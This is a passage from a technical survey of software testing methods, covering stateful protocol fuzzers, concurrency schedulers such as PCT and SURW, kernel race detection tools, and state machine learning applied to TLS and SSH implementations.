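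| Fuzzer | Main change from AFLNet | Speed | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateAFL | State labels from memory | 0.88× | −0.34% |
| ChatAFL | Grammar from a language model | 1.11× | −2.13% (text-based servers only) |
| HNPFuzzer | Faster message delivery, fewer restarts | 4.88× | +3.13% |
| NSFuzz | State labels from program variables, faster synchronisation | 7.20× | +8.56% |
| APFuzz | State variables found automatically, grammar for binary messages | 5.19× | +10.03% |

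The two fuzzers with the largest gains also run much faster than AFLNet, so the averages don't show how much the new state labels helped. Better labels probably explain StateAFL's result on the mail server Exim, where it covered 42% more branches than AFLNet despite running more slowly. HNPFuzzer, which runs faster than AFLNet but uses the same status codes, gained only 5% there. Better labels can't explain APFuzz's 36% gain on DNSmasq, where its map contained a single state.

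The fuzzers again rank differently by crashes than by coverage. On the three servers for which the team reports crashes, AFLNet found 8 distinct crashes and StateAFL found 12, although StateAFL's average coverage was slightly lower. APFuzz found 13.

Results can also depend on how experimenters connect each tool to the server. Ba and colleagues measured 4.5% more branch coverage for SGFuzz than for AFLNet on Live555, while Wang and colleagues measured 39% less.

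### A simple method does well in 2026

The November 2026 evaluation by Siroš and colleagues removes one of these complications by using the same delivery mechanism for every fuzzer. Each of the three targets simulates a whole wireless network inside one program, so no messages pass through the operating system's network code. The targets are OpenThread, which commercial products use for wireless networking, and the Wi-Fi and LTE models of the research simulator ns-3.

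They compared three fuzzers in ten 24-hour runs. The first, Concat, is the old workaround of joining messages into one file, here used with AFL++, a modern successor to AFL. The second is a newer implementation of AFLNet. The third is the team's own tool, InterceptFuzz, which stores observed message sequences as a tree. For each test, it picks a point in the tree, replays the messages that lead there, and sends a mutated one. By the end of the OpenThread runs, the deepest point it had kept was typically 46 messages in, compared with four in the original recording.

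| Fuzzer | Extra branches, OpenThread | Extra branches, ns-3 Wi-Fi | Kinds of crash in OpenThread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | 1,689 | 233 | 0 |
| Concat | 3,969 | 755 | 7 |
| InterceptFuzz | 4,281 | 867 | 7 |

Concat was three times as fast as AFLNet on OpenThread. On the Wi-Fi model the two were equally fast, but Concat still reached three times as many branches beyond those the original recording runs, so speed can't be the whole explanation for its better coverage. InterceptFuzz's main advantage over Concat was finding the rarer crashes in more of its runs.

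This result counts against AFLNet, whose creators had criticised joined-up files as inefficient, but the test suited AFLNet poorly. These protocols have no status codes, so Siroš and colleagues had to use the type of each reply as a label. AFLNet also never got past the stage where a device joins the OpenThread network, and they could not explain why. On the LTE model, the three fuzzers covered similar amounts of code. On the Wi-Fi model, AFLNet found the most kinds of crash, 21 against 20 for InterceptFuzz and 17 for Concat, probably because most of those bugs were in code that reads every incoming message.

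Joining messages into one file is a sensible first attempt for a tester who already has a fast harness, because it needs no state labels and works with the fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz already runs.

### System calls and blockchain transactions

Syzkaller applies the same loop to another kind of trace, a series of system calls. It relies on written descriptions of the arguments each call accepts and what it returns. Opening a file, for example, returns a number that identifies the open file, and the calls that read or close the file need that number. Syzkaller uses the descriptions to build short programs in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. It then inserts or removes calls, changes their arguments, and keeps programs that reach new kernel code.

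Without the descriptions, most random programs would fail at the first call that needs a valid file. Nyx-Net represents network traffic similarly, with one operation that opens a connection and another that sends a message over an open connection. In both cases, the types rule out many meaningless traces before the fuzzer runs them.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, and its balances and other stored values persist between transactions, so a fuzzer for contracts uses a series of transactions as its trace. It varies which functions it calls, in what order, with which arguments and from which accounts, and runs the series on a private copy of the blockchain. A contract might pay a refund twice only if its owner closes a sale after a customer's deposit and before the refund claim. As with the double withdrawal, the tester must supply a rule about the money, which the fuzzer can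 check after each transaction.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Network fuzzers have the same difficulty detecting broken rules. The shortcut in Live555 violated the protocol standard, but AFLNet reported a failure only when the server mishandled memory. If the shortcut had only let a client skip a login, as the libssh flaw did, AFLNet might have recorded the transition on its map without reporting a failure.

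*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) describes a method in which testers write rules that check individual parts of each message. Some rules are simple. *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of detecting servers that attackers can use to multiply traffic. The oracle checks the ratio of reply size to request size, which the fuzzer can also use to guide its search. But each property being tested needs its own oracle, and often a different way of generating inputs.

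### What the harness leaves out

Automated fuzzers still need a lot of manual preparation. To use AFLNet, someone has to write code that separates messages and reads status codes, write a script that undoes each test's changes to files and databases, and choose waiting times. Language models now write some harnesses, but a person still has to decide what the harness should leave out.

Siroš and colleagues' OpenThread harness skips decryption because they assume the attacker already holds the network's key. Their fuzzers also change messages in both directions, although a real attacker controls only one side. Some crashes may therefore need a message that no attacker could send, and it is difficult to tell which. To save time, they left AddressSanitizer out of the main runs and used it afterwards on the inputs that the fuzzers had kept. This can miss an input that corrupted memory without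 crashing and ran no new code, because the fuzzer would already have discarded it.

A harness that does not mutate the prefix also misses flaws that need an unusual login followed by an unusual command. InterceptFuzz partly avoids this problem by adding mutated messages to its stored prefixes as it runs.

Sequence fuzzers usually do not search over timing at all. Coverage feedback is reliable only if the same trace produces the same behaviour each time, so ProFuzzBench patches its servers to remove randomness, and the wireless simulators run on a virtual clock with a fixed random seed. This makes crashes easy to reproduce but removes the variation that could expose a race condition. To search over thread order as well, a fuzzer needs some control over which thread runs next.

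## Controlling the order in which threads run

Developers often look for race conditions by stress testing, which means running the same test thousands of times on a heavily loaded machine. This is inefficient because the same few interleavings occur again and again. The operating system's scheduler usually lets a thread run until the thread has to wait or has used up its share of time, and many short tests finish before either happens.

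In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues measured how many event orders testing covers in a small program whose threads share a queue of work. They marked 14 events in one thread and six in another, which makes 84 pairs of events, each with two possible orders. Stress testing never covered more than 20% of these 168 possibilities and found no new ones after 8,192 runs. Their randomized scheduler eventually covered all 168.

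### Taking over, recording and replaying

A controlled scheduler lets only one thread run at a time. The testing tool adds a call to the scheduler at each step that could affect another thread, such as a memory access, a lock operation or a system call. At each call, the scheduler pauses the thread and chooses which thread runs next. Some tools add these calls by rewriting the compiled program, so the tester doesn't need to change the source code. The prototype by Burckhardt and colleagues slowed programs by a factor of two to three.

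Developers can replay an interleaving from a list of the scheduler's decisions, provided that everything else, such as the clock, random numbers and network traffic, is the same in each run. If the scheduler makes its decisions with a random number generator, developers can store the generator's seed instead of the list.

Controlling the order of threads can also make a correct program hang. Suppose one thread repeatedly checks a variable until a second thread changes it. If the scheduler always picks the first thread, the second never makes the change. Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler looks for threads that seem to make no progress and occasionally lowers their priority.

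The simplest way to choose the next thread is to flip a coin at every step, which is called a random walk. This works well on the two withdrawals from one account. The withdrawals are safe only if one thread runs the first three steps. This has a probability of 1/4, so the random walk exposes the double payment in three runs out of four.

Choosing which thread runs next by coin flip works badly on longer threads. If a bug appears only when one thread completes 20 steps before the other begins, the coin has to land the same way 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs. Favouring one thread would help find this bug, but would make it even harder to find a bug that requires the other thread to finish first.

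### Random priorities

Burckhardt and colleagues introduced probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which makes far fewer random choices. It relies on bug depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee the bug appears. If one thread uses an object before another has created it, a single constraint can be enough, so the depth is 1. The double withdrawal has depth 2 because A and B must each read the balance before the other records a new one. A deadlock between two threads that take two locks in opposite orders also has depth 2.

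The tester supplies the number of threads n, an upper limit k on the total number of steps, and the depth d to search for. PCT then works as follows:

1. Give the threads the priorities d to d + n − 1 in random order. The priorities 1 to d − 1 stay free for later.
2. For each i from 1 to d − 1, pick a random step between 1 and k as change point i.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When the run reaches change point i, lower the priority of the current thread to d − i.

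For the withdrawals, n = 2, k = 6 and d = 2, so the threads start at priorities 2 and 3 and the run has one change point. Suppose A starts at 3. If the change point falls after A's first or second step, A drops to priority 1 after reading the balance but before recording a new one. B then runs from start to finish, and A continues with the outdated balance. If the change point falls after any of the other four steps, one withdrawal finishes before the other begins. The same holds if B starts at 3, so PCT exposes the bug in one run out of three.

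PCT's guarantee for any program with at most n threads and k steps, and any bug of depth d, is:

```
chance of exposing the bug in one run  ≥  1 / (n × k^(d−1))
```

For the withdrawals, this gives 1/12.

The proof compares PCT with an imaginary scheduler that is given the bug in advance. A bug of depth d requires d events, b1 to bd, to happen in that order, each after certain events in other threads. The imaginary scheduler gives the thread containing b1 the lowest starting priority, so that the events that must precede b1 run first. When a thread is about to execute one of the later events, the scheduler lowers that thread's priority to d − 1 for b2, d − 2 for b3, and so on. Because later events get lower priorities, the events occur in the required order, and the bug always appears.

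PCT has no information about these events, but it produces exactly the same run if its random choices match. The right thread gets the lowest starting priority with probability 1/n. Each of the d − 1 change points falls on the right step with probability 1/k. These choices are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the formula.

The real chance is often higher because several sets of choices can expose the same bug. For the withdrawals, either thread can go first and either of two change points works, so four combinations succeed and the real chance is four times the guarantee.

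If each run succeeds with probability p, then r runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. When p is small, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The next table uses two threads and 1,000 steps.

| Bug depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 million | about 6 million |

At 100 runs a second, the search takes a minute for depth 2 and almost 17 hours for depth 3. The guarantee applies to one test input at a time, so PCT won't find a bug that needs a different input, however long it runs.

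Real programs have far more than 1,000 steps, so Burckhardt and colleagues place change points only at operations through which threads can affect each other. Still, a test of Firefox with 12 threads had about 3 million such operations, which makes the guaranteed chance of finding a bug of depth 2 about 1 in 36 million. They did find a new bug in Firefox, but with d set to 1, when PCT uses no change points. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, improve the odds by picking a few variables at random and placing change points only where the program accesses them. They expect this to work because most concurrency bugs involve only one or two variables.

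Burckhardt and colleagues ran programs with known bugs a million times each to measure how often each method exposed the bug. The "random pauses" column shows results from runs in which threads sometimes slept briefly before synchronising.

| Program | Stress testing | Random pauses | PCT | PCT's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT (scientific computing) | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes (scientific computing) | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
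| Work-stealing queue | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 0% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0.002% |

PCT fell slightly short of its guarantee on Splash-Barnes because the scheduler sometimes lowers priorities to prevent the program from hanging. It scored high on Pbzip2 largely because of a special rule that delays the main thread just before it exits, which is when this bug appears.

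The team also compared PCT with CHESS, a tool that tries interleavings with few preemptions first. CHESS found the bug in the work-stealing queue after about 200 runs, and PCT found it on its sixth run. PCT was probably lucky, since a 0.2% chance per run means finding the bug takes 500 runs on average.

### Sampling interleavings evenly

A random walk also makes some interleavings more likely than others when threads differ in length. Suppose thread X has one step and thread Y has three. X's step can come first, second, third or last, so there are four interleavings. If a coin flip decides which thread runs next, X goes first with probability 1/2, although that is only one of the four interleavings.

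*Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing* (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by weighting each thread by its number of remaining steps. At the start, X has one step left and Y has three, so X goes first with probability 1/4. If Y goes first, it then has two steps left, so X goes next with probability 1/3. The probability that X goes second is therefore 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/4.

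| Order | Random walk | Weighted by remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Y, Y | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Y, X, Y, Y | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Y, Y, X, Y | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Y, Y, Y, X | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The weights work because the number of ways to complete a run after choosing a thread is proportional to the number of steps that thread has left. Two threads of five steps each have 252 interleavings. A random walk produces each of the two most likely ones with probability 1/32, but more than half of the others with probability only 1/512 each. PCT is also uneven, and with d set to 10, it did not produce 38 of the 252 in more than 25,000 runs.

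But most steps in a real program are irrelevant to any given bug. If two threads each update a log 1,000 times and access the account balance five times, almost all of the variation between interleavings comes from the order of the log updates. Zhao and colleagues' full method, selectively uniform random walk (SURW), therefore takes a set of "interesting" steps, such as the accesses to the balance. It chooses in advance which thread will perform the next interesting step, weighting each thread by how many interesting steps it has left. Other threads can keep running, but must wait if they reach an interesting step. This samples the orders of the interesting steps evenly without ruling out any interleaving of the whole program.

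The tester can name the interesting steps, but in the main experiments the tool picked a shared variable at random, after one trial run to count the accesses. On 39 benchmark programs with known bugs, SURW exposed 35 bugs, PCT 33 and the random walk 21. SURW found an average of 34.9 bugs per session, compared with 31.75 without the selection of steps and 29.75 without the even weighting.

PCT did much worse on 1,500 artificial bugs that another team had planted in 15 programs. SURW found 944 of them and the random walk 489, but PCT found at most 461. Many of these bugs are deep, with depths up to 12, and runs can last millions of steps, so PCT's guaranteed chance of finding them is close to zero. If real bugs are mostly shallow, this benchmark exaggerates PCT's weakness. SURW samples exactly evenly only if threads never have to wait for each other, and it needs an accurate count of the steps.

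### Fuzzing the schedule

PCT and SURW start from scratch on every run. *Greybox Fuzzing for Concurrency Testing* (Wolff, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the mutation-fuzzing loop to interleavings. Its tool, RFF, keeps a corpus of schedules and mutates them.

Code coverage is a poor signal for interleavings, so RFF records which write supplied each read's value. If two runs carry out the same events and every read gets its value from the same write, they follow the same path through the program, so testing one is enough. RFF's schedules are lists of constraints such as "this read must get its value from that write". It mutates these constraints and tries to steer the threads to satisfy them.

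Wolff and colleagues illustrate this with a program in which 100 threads each set a variable `a` to 1 and then set `b` to −1. Another thread checks both variables and fails if `a` has changed but `b` hasn't. The failure occurs only if the checker runs after some thread's first step but before any thread's second step. Choosing evenly among interleavings would trigger it about 3 times in 100 trillion runs. PCT has almost no chance either, because the checker must come before 100 steps, which makes the depth at least 101. But the checker can only read each variable's initial value or the value set by one line of code, which leaves only four combinations of constraints. RFF found the failure in about six runs.

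SURW also succeeded on a version with 99 such threads, within 200 runs on average. A single well-timed switch between threads is enough to trigger this failure, so a bug can have a very high depth even if it needs very few preemptions.

RFF found the bug in an average of 46 of 49 programs with concurrency bugs, more than any other tool tested. Other schedulers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to learn from earlier runs.

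### Existing tests for Java programs

Many of these schedulers are hard to use on ordinary software. Java programs, for example, run on a virtual machine that has its own threads for tasks such as freeing unused memory. A tool that controls all threads through the operating system wastes effort on the virtual machine's threads. A tool that replaces the virtual machine is slower and may not support current Java versions.

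*Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that controls only the application's threads. The tool adds a lock for each synchronisation operation and uses these locks to control which thread may continue. The original operations stay in place, and developers don't have to change their code. Fray switches between threads only at synchronisation points. This is enough to reproduce any concurrency bug in a program without data races, as long as nothing else, such as a timer, varies between runs.

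Programs without data races can still fail, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Two threads take the numbers 0 and 1 from a safe shared counter. The thread with 0 waits for a signal from the other, and each thread then stores its number in a shared variable. If the signal comes before the first thread starts to wait, that thread waits forever. If the signal comes later, the threads may store their numbers in either order, and the test fails if the final value is 0.

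Li and colleagues ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from three widely used projects, Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava. They found 18 concurrency bugs, which could make 371 of the tests fail. Developers confirmed 16 and had fixed 12 by the time of publication. Some were already known, but developers hadn't been able to reproduce them. This is stronger evidence that Fray is useful in practice than a benchmark score would be, because the projects are mature and their developers had written the tests for other purposes.

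### Communication points in a kernel

Two kernel threads may perform a huge number of memory accesses, most of which can't affect the other thread. Changing the order of two accesses can change the result if they come from different threads and touch overlapping memory, and at least one is a write. These pairs are called communication points, and kernel tools differ in how they find and use them.

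In *RAZZER*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues first search the kernel's source code for pairs of instructions whose memory accesses might conflict. The results include many pairs that can never conflict. Their tool, Razzer, then fuzzes the kernel with one thread until it finds a series of system calls that runs both instructions of a pair. It splits the calls between two threads and uses a modified hypervisor to stop each thread at its instruction, so that the two accesses can occur together.

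Razzer found 30 new races in Linux, of which developers confirmed 16. It reproduced three known races in 7 to 26 minutes each, while Syzkaller found none of them in ten hours. An emulated version of SKI, an earlier tool that varies thread order at random, needed 6,435 to 27,132 interleavings to find these races, compared with 23 to 56 for Razzer. Both comparisons cover only these three races.

Running both instructions isn't always enough to trigger a bug. In the network-tunnel bug described earlier, the two threads must also use the same tunnel. Snowboard, the system by Gong and colleagues, accounts for this by predicting write-read pairs from recorded memory accesses. It keeps a pair only if the write would change the value that the other thread reads. It then groups similar pairs and tests one from each group, starting with the rarest, since ordinary use is less likely to have exposed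 bugs there. During the test, the scheduler switches threads around the predicted accesses. Snowboard found 14 new bugs, and developers confirmed 12 of them.

Some bugs depend on the order of more than one pair of memory accesses. *SEGFUZZ* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues) describes a kernel function that reads the same network setting twice. The function skips preparing a data structure if the setting is on at the first read, and uses that structure if the setting is off at the second read. The bug appears only if another thread turns the setting off between the two reads.

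A fuzzer that records single pairs can miss this. If it first runs the interleaving in which the other thread turns the setting off before both reads, it records that each read received the new value. In the harmful interleaving, the second read again receives the new value, so the fuzzer records nothing new and may stop running the test.

SegFuzz instead divides each run into segments of up to four related memory accesses and records their order. It then swaps accesses within a segment to produce an order it hasn't tried. In the example, moving the first read ahead of the write gives the harmful interleaving directly. The limit of four comes from an older survey, in which 97 of 105 concurrency bugs depended on the order of at most four accesses. The SegFuzz team checked 15 recent kernel fixes and found that 14 of the bugs also depended on at most four accesses, but only six on two or fewer.

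SegFuzz found 21 new harmful bugs in parts of Linux that Syzkaller had been testing for years. It found known bugs 4.1 times as fast on average as Snowboard and KRACE, another kernel fuzzer.

### Testing a suspected race with delays

A person who suspects a race from reading code already knows which accesses matter, but needs to find out whether the harmful order is possible. They usually insert a pause between the two steps by hand, limit it to the thread under test, recompile the kernel and run the test. If nothing happens, the pause may be in the wrong place or the bug may not exist, so this takes a lot of trial and error.

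Project Zero, Google's security research team, released tools called MAccConc in September 2026 to make this easier. The tools run a test with two threads and record the kernel's memory accesses, using calls that the compiler normally inserts for a version of AddressSanitizer. They then use this record to list the communication points.

The tools then need to recognise the same access in a later run. MAccConc does this with count-augmented stack traces. An ordinary stack trace lists the functions that led to a point in the program, and this version also records which call to each function it was. For example, a trace might identify the first access made by a particular instruction during the second call to the function that releases a lock, within the first call to the function that receives network data. This description usually remains valid when unrelated parts of the run change. A memory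 address can't identify the access across runs, because the kernel may put the data somewhere else next time. The instruction's position in the code isn't enough either, because many parts of the kernel share functions such as the one that copies memory.

MAccConc uses shared flags to force an order. One thread sets a flag when it reaches a chosen access, and the other waits at its own access until the flag is set. In the graphical version, a tester can right-click on two accesses to require that one comes before the other. The automatic version tries every order in which thread A runs up to a communication point, thread B takes over, and A then continues, which would catch the double withdrawal.

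Project Zero demonstrates the automatic version with two system calls, `dup` and `close`. A program refers to each open file by a number. `dup` creates a second number for an open file, and `close` releases a number so the kernel can reuse it. In the demonstration, one thread calls `dup` on file number 5 while another calls `close` on it.

In a normal run, `dup` returned 6, the next free number. MAccConc then tried 11 thread orders. In three, `dup` failed because the file was already closed. In seven, it returned 6. In the remaining one, it returned 5, the number of the file it was supposed to copy, because `dup` looked up file 5, `close` released the number, and `dup` then picked it as the lowest free one. This behaviour is surprising but correct, so MAccConc reached a rare interleaving but did not find a bug.

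Seven of the 11 attempts timed out, which MAccConc can't always prevent. If thread A pauses while holding a lock that thread B needs, the requested order is impossible, and both threads wait until a time limit expires. MAccConc doesn't yet record when threads take and release locks, so it can't rule out such orders in advance. It also misses some accesses to a thread's private working memory and most of the kernel's background work. If the kernel crashes, the record of the run is lost. The command-line tools handle only two threads, although this is enough for nearly all the bugs in the kernel study by Gong, Lin and colleagues. Testers have to use a modified kernel, and the program to combine MAccConc with a fuzzer doesn't exist yet.

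*Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* controls thread order with eBPF, which lets a user load small, automatically checked programs into a running kernel. One of these programs can act as a scheduler and decide which thread runs next. The scheduler controls the whole run and can use a general search method such as PCT, so it suits a search for unknown bugs. MAccConc, which makes a thread wait at one exact memory access, is better for checking a specific suspicion and for showing a developer exactly which accesses conflict.

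### Data-race detectors as oracles

A scheduler can reach the harmful interleaving without anyone noticing. PCT's guarantee covers only the order of events, so detecting the failure still requires an oracle, such as a crash or a failed check in the program.

A data-race detector makes this easier because it can report a race even when the run does no damage. The original bank program has no locks, and nothing enforces an order between the two threads' accesses to the balance. A detector such as ThreadSanitizer can report this even if A finishes before B starts. The tester still needs a run in which both threads access the balance, but the bank doesn't have to pay twice.

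Data-race detectors miss logical races, such as the double payment with a lock around each read and write, because every access is synchronised. Four of the 14 bugs Snowboard found were not data races. Two of those four crashed the kernel, and another caused file-system errors.

Detectors also report races that developers accept. A kernel may let several threads update a performance counter without a lock, because a slightly wrong count matters less than the delay a lock would add. Zhang, Bai and colleagues judged that most of the data races they found were benign. Experts have to spend time sorting the harmful races from the benign ones.

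*Race Directed Random Testing of Concurrent Programs* (2008) describes RaceFuzzer, which automates part of this sorting. It uses a random scheduler to bring together the two accesses in each pair that a detector has flagged. This confirms which races are real and may show that one leads to an error. If no error appears, the race could still be harmful in an interleaving or on an input that RaceFuzzer didn't try. The paper also notes that tracking every memory access changes a program's timing, which can hide the race the tester is looking for.

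### Reordering inside the processor

The schedulers described so far mostly assume that each thread's steps take effect in the order they appear in the program. Modern processors can change that order to save time. Suppose a thread fills in a message and then marks it as ready. On some processors, including Apple's M1, another thread may read the "ready" mark before the message is complete, unless the programmer has added a memory barrier, an instruction that keeps the two writes in order. Breakpoints hide such bugs, because earlier writes take effect while the thread is paused. *OZZ* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues) solves this by replacing memory accesses with functions that can deliberately delay a write or return an older value. It controls this reordering and the order of threads together, and exposed 11 new Linux bugs, all of which developers fixed. It doesn't cover a later write overtaking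 an earlier read, which few processors allow. For ordinary programs, *Probabilistic Concurrency Testing for Weak Memory Programs* (Gao, Chakraborty and Ozkan, 2023) extended PCT to this kind of reordering and exposed bugs more often than an existing tool, C11Tester.

### Simulating distributed systems

In a distributed system, such as a database spread over several machines, the order of messages matters as much as the order of threads, and machines can fail at any moment. A fault-injecting simulator runs all the servers inside one program with a simulated network, disk and clock. It controls when each message arrives, and it can lose or delay messages or crash a server between two steps. For example, it might crash a bank's main server after that server pays out money but before it notifies the backup server, then check whether the backup pays again. The random seed determines every event,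 so a developer can replay the failure exactly, and the simulated clock can skip hours of waiting. In *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) seek a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug, as PCT has for threads. However, a simulator can only produce the kinds of failure its developers built into it, and replay works only if the servers get their time, random numbers and messages from the simulator.

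## Inferring a system's state machine by testing it

AFLNet builds a rough map of a server's states while it looks for crashes, but the purpose of active automata learning is to build the map. A program called a learner sends traces to a system, records the replies, and builds a state machine that predicts the replies to any other trace. A person or a checking program then searches the state machine for forbidden paths, such as one that reaches private files without a login. This method can find flaws that don't cause crashes, and the tester doesn't need the system's source code.

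AFLNet labels a state with the latest status code. A learner instead treats two traces as leading to the same state only if the system has responded in the same way to the same continuations after both. This comparison would expose the flaw in the toy server with the commands REQUEST, USE and RELEASE, as long as the server's replies show whether it accepted a command. In a correct server, RELEASE leads back to the starting state, where the server refuses USE. In the state machine inferred from the faulty server, RELEASE leaves the state unchanged, and the server still accepts USE.

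### L* on a login server

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the classic learning algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner resets the system, sends one trace and records the result. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a trace on which the machine and the system differ. Angluin's version works with yes-or-no answers, but the version below records a server's replies.

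Suppose a login server accepts two messages, USER and PASS, where PASS always carries the correct password. It has three states:

| State | Reply to USER | Reply to PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OK, go to "name given" | NO, stay |
| Name given | OK, stay | OK, go to "logged in" |
| Logged in | OK, stay | NO, stay |

The learner has only the two message names and a way to reset the server. It records replies in an observation table, in which each row is a trace and each column is a continuation. A cell holds the reply to the last message of the continuation. The learner starts with the empty trace and its two extensions:

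| Trace so far | Then USER | Then PASS |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | OK | NO |
| USER | OK | OK |
| PASS | OK | NO |

It then proceeds as follows:

1. **Closedness.** Every extension must match the row of a known state. The row for USER doesn't match the row for the empty trace, so USER leads to a new state. The learner adds the extensions USER, USER and USER, PASS. Both match existing rows, so the table is now closed.
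2. **Proposed machine.** The table has two different rows, so the learner proposes a machine with two states. The row for USER, PASS looks like the row for the empty trace, so in this machine a successful login leads back to the start.
3. **Counterexample.** An equivalence query returns the trace USER, PASS, USER, PASS. The machine predicts OK for the last message, but the server replies NO. The learner adds this trace and all its beginnings to the known rows, along with their extensions.
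4. **Consistency.** Two known rows that look the same must still look the same after one more message. The rows for the empty trace and for USER, PASS are identical, but they differ once USER follows, because the server then answers PASS with OK in one case and NO in the other. The learner adds the continuation USER, PASS as a new column.

The new column separates the start from the logged-in state:

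| Trace so far | Then USER | Then PASS | Then USER, PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | OK | NO | OK |
| USER | OK | OK | OK |
| USER, PASS | OK | NO | NO |

Every other row matches one of these three, so the learner proposes the correct three-state machine. The full table has 11 rows and 33 cells, and filling it takes 28 different traces.

### The cost of learning and the cost of checking

Let n be the number of states, k the number of message types and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most n − 1 of them. Each counterexample adds at most m rows to the table, and each row has k extensions, one per message type. In Angluin's version, the table has at most n columns, so the number of membership queries grows roughly as k × m × n².

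Newer algorithms need fewer queries. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola et al., 2025) gives a growth rate of kn² + n log m for one of them, TTT. With 60 message types (k) and 39 states (n), kn² is about 91,000, whereas there are 778 million possible traces of length five alone.

Equivalence queries require the most testing because nobody can answer them directly for a real server. Testers approximate them by sending more traces and comparing the replies with the proposed machine's predictions. The W-method, a standard approach, is guaranteed to find an error in the proposed machine if the system has at most d more states than the machine. It must try every sequence of roughly d messages from every known state, so the number of tests grows as k^d, where k is the number of message types. With 20 message types, that is 8,000 sequences per known state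 for three undiscovered states and 3.2 million for five.

Choosing tests more cleverly can't remove this worst case. The undiscovered states might form a chain in which one particular message leads onwards, every other message leads back, and all the replies look normal until the end. The tester then can't tell whether it is getting closer, as with the five-message flaw described earlier. A learned machine is therefore a well-tested guess, and if it contains no forbidden path, the system may still have one.

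### Nine implementations of TLS

TLS protects most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys before exchanging data. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, learned state machines for nine implementations, some in several versions. They used a modified version of L* and, for the main server tests, up to eight message types.

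The machines had 6 to 16 states. Learning each one took 909 to 26,937 queries and from 6 minutes to over 8 hours. In every case, checking the proposed machines took more queries than building them.

De Ruiter and Poll left out equivalence tests that continue after the server has closed the connection, because further messages reveal nothing. For one GnuTLS server, this cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126. The implementation that took longest to learn kept the connection open at the end, so it benefited less from this shortcut.

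They then inspected the machines by hand for unexpected states and for more than one path to a successful exchange of data. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations:

| Implementation | Extra behaviour in the learned machine | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Java's TLS library | A second path to data exchange, without the client's message that switches on encryption | The server accepted unencrypted data from the client |
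| GnuTLS | A parallel set of states, which a keep-alive message during the handshake could enter | The server erased its record of earlier handshake messages, which it needs to detect tampering |
| OpenSSL | An unexpected change of keys after a completed handshake | The server used the same keys in both directions |

Only the Java flaw appeared as a second successful path, so checking only for such paths would have missed the other two, neither of which required a crash. Developers fixed all three flaws. When de Ruiter and Poll inferred the state machine of a newer version of GnuTLS, it had 7 states instead of 12, and the parallel states were gone.

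Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues independently found the Java flaw in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015) by testing implementations for deviations from a handmade reference state machine. Learning a state machine doesn't require a reference, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is wrong and whether it is dangerous.

### Checking rules during learning

A model checker can do part of this inspection. It takes a rule, such as "no files before login", and searches the state machine for a trace that breaks it. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) describes general rules about authentication, confidentiality and keys that testers can reuse across protocols. In 2017, Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues checked three SSH servers, which provide secure remote logins, against 12 requirements and found that every server violated at least one.

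Most studies check the rules only on the final inferred machine. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) also checks every intermediate machine. If a machine contains a forbidden trace, the tool runs that trace on the real system. If the system also breaks the rule, the tool has confirmed a bug. Otherwise, the system's reply is a counterexample that the tool uses to improve the machine.

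On 77 benchmark systems, this method found violations using an average of 3.4% of the queries that learning the full machine first would take. One system had 3,966 states, but learned machines with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules. Testers with clear rules can therefore find many bugs in systems too large to learn completely.

The benchmarks favour learning in one respect. Pellen and colleagues simulated the systems from state machines that earlier studies had learned, so any bug those studies missed was missing from the simulations. The simulations also always gave the same reply to the same trace, unlike many real servers.

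### SSH servers in 2025

*A2ABreak* (2026) notes that state machine learning has since exposed serious flaws in other protocols, including a complete authentication bypass in DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that can lose messages.

SSH is a harder target because it permits optional messages during the handshake. After researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit this, developers adopted a stricter mode that requires a server to end the connection if it receives any message the handshake doesn't need. Ordinary clients don't send such messages, so normal use doesn't show whether a server follows this rule.

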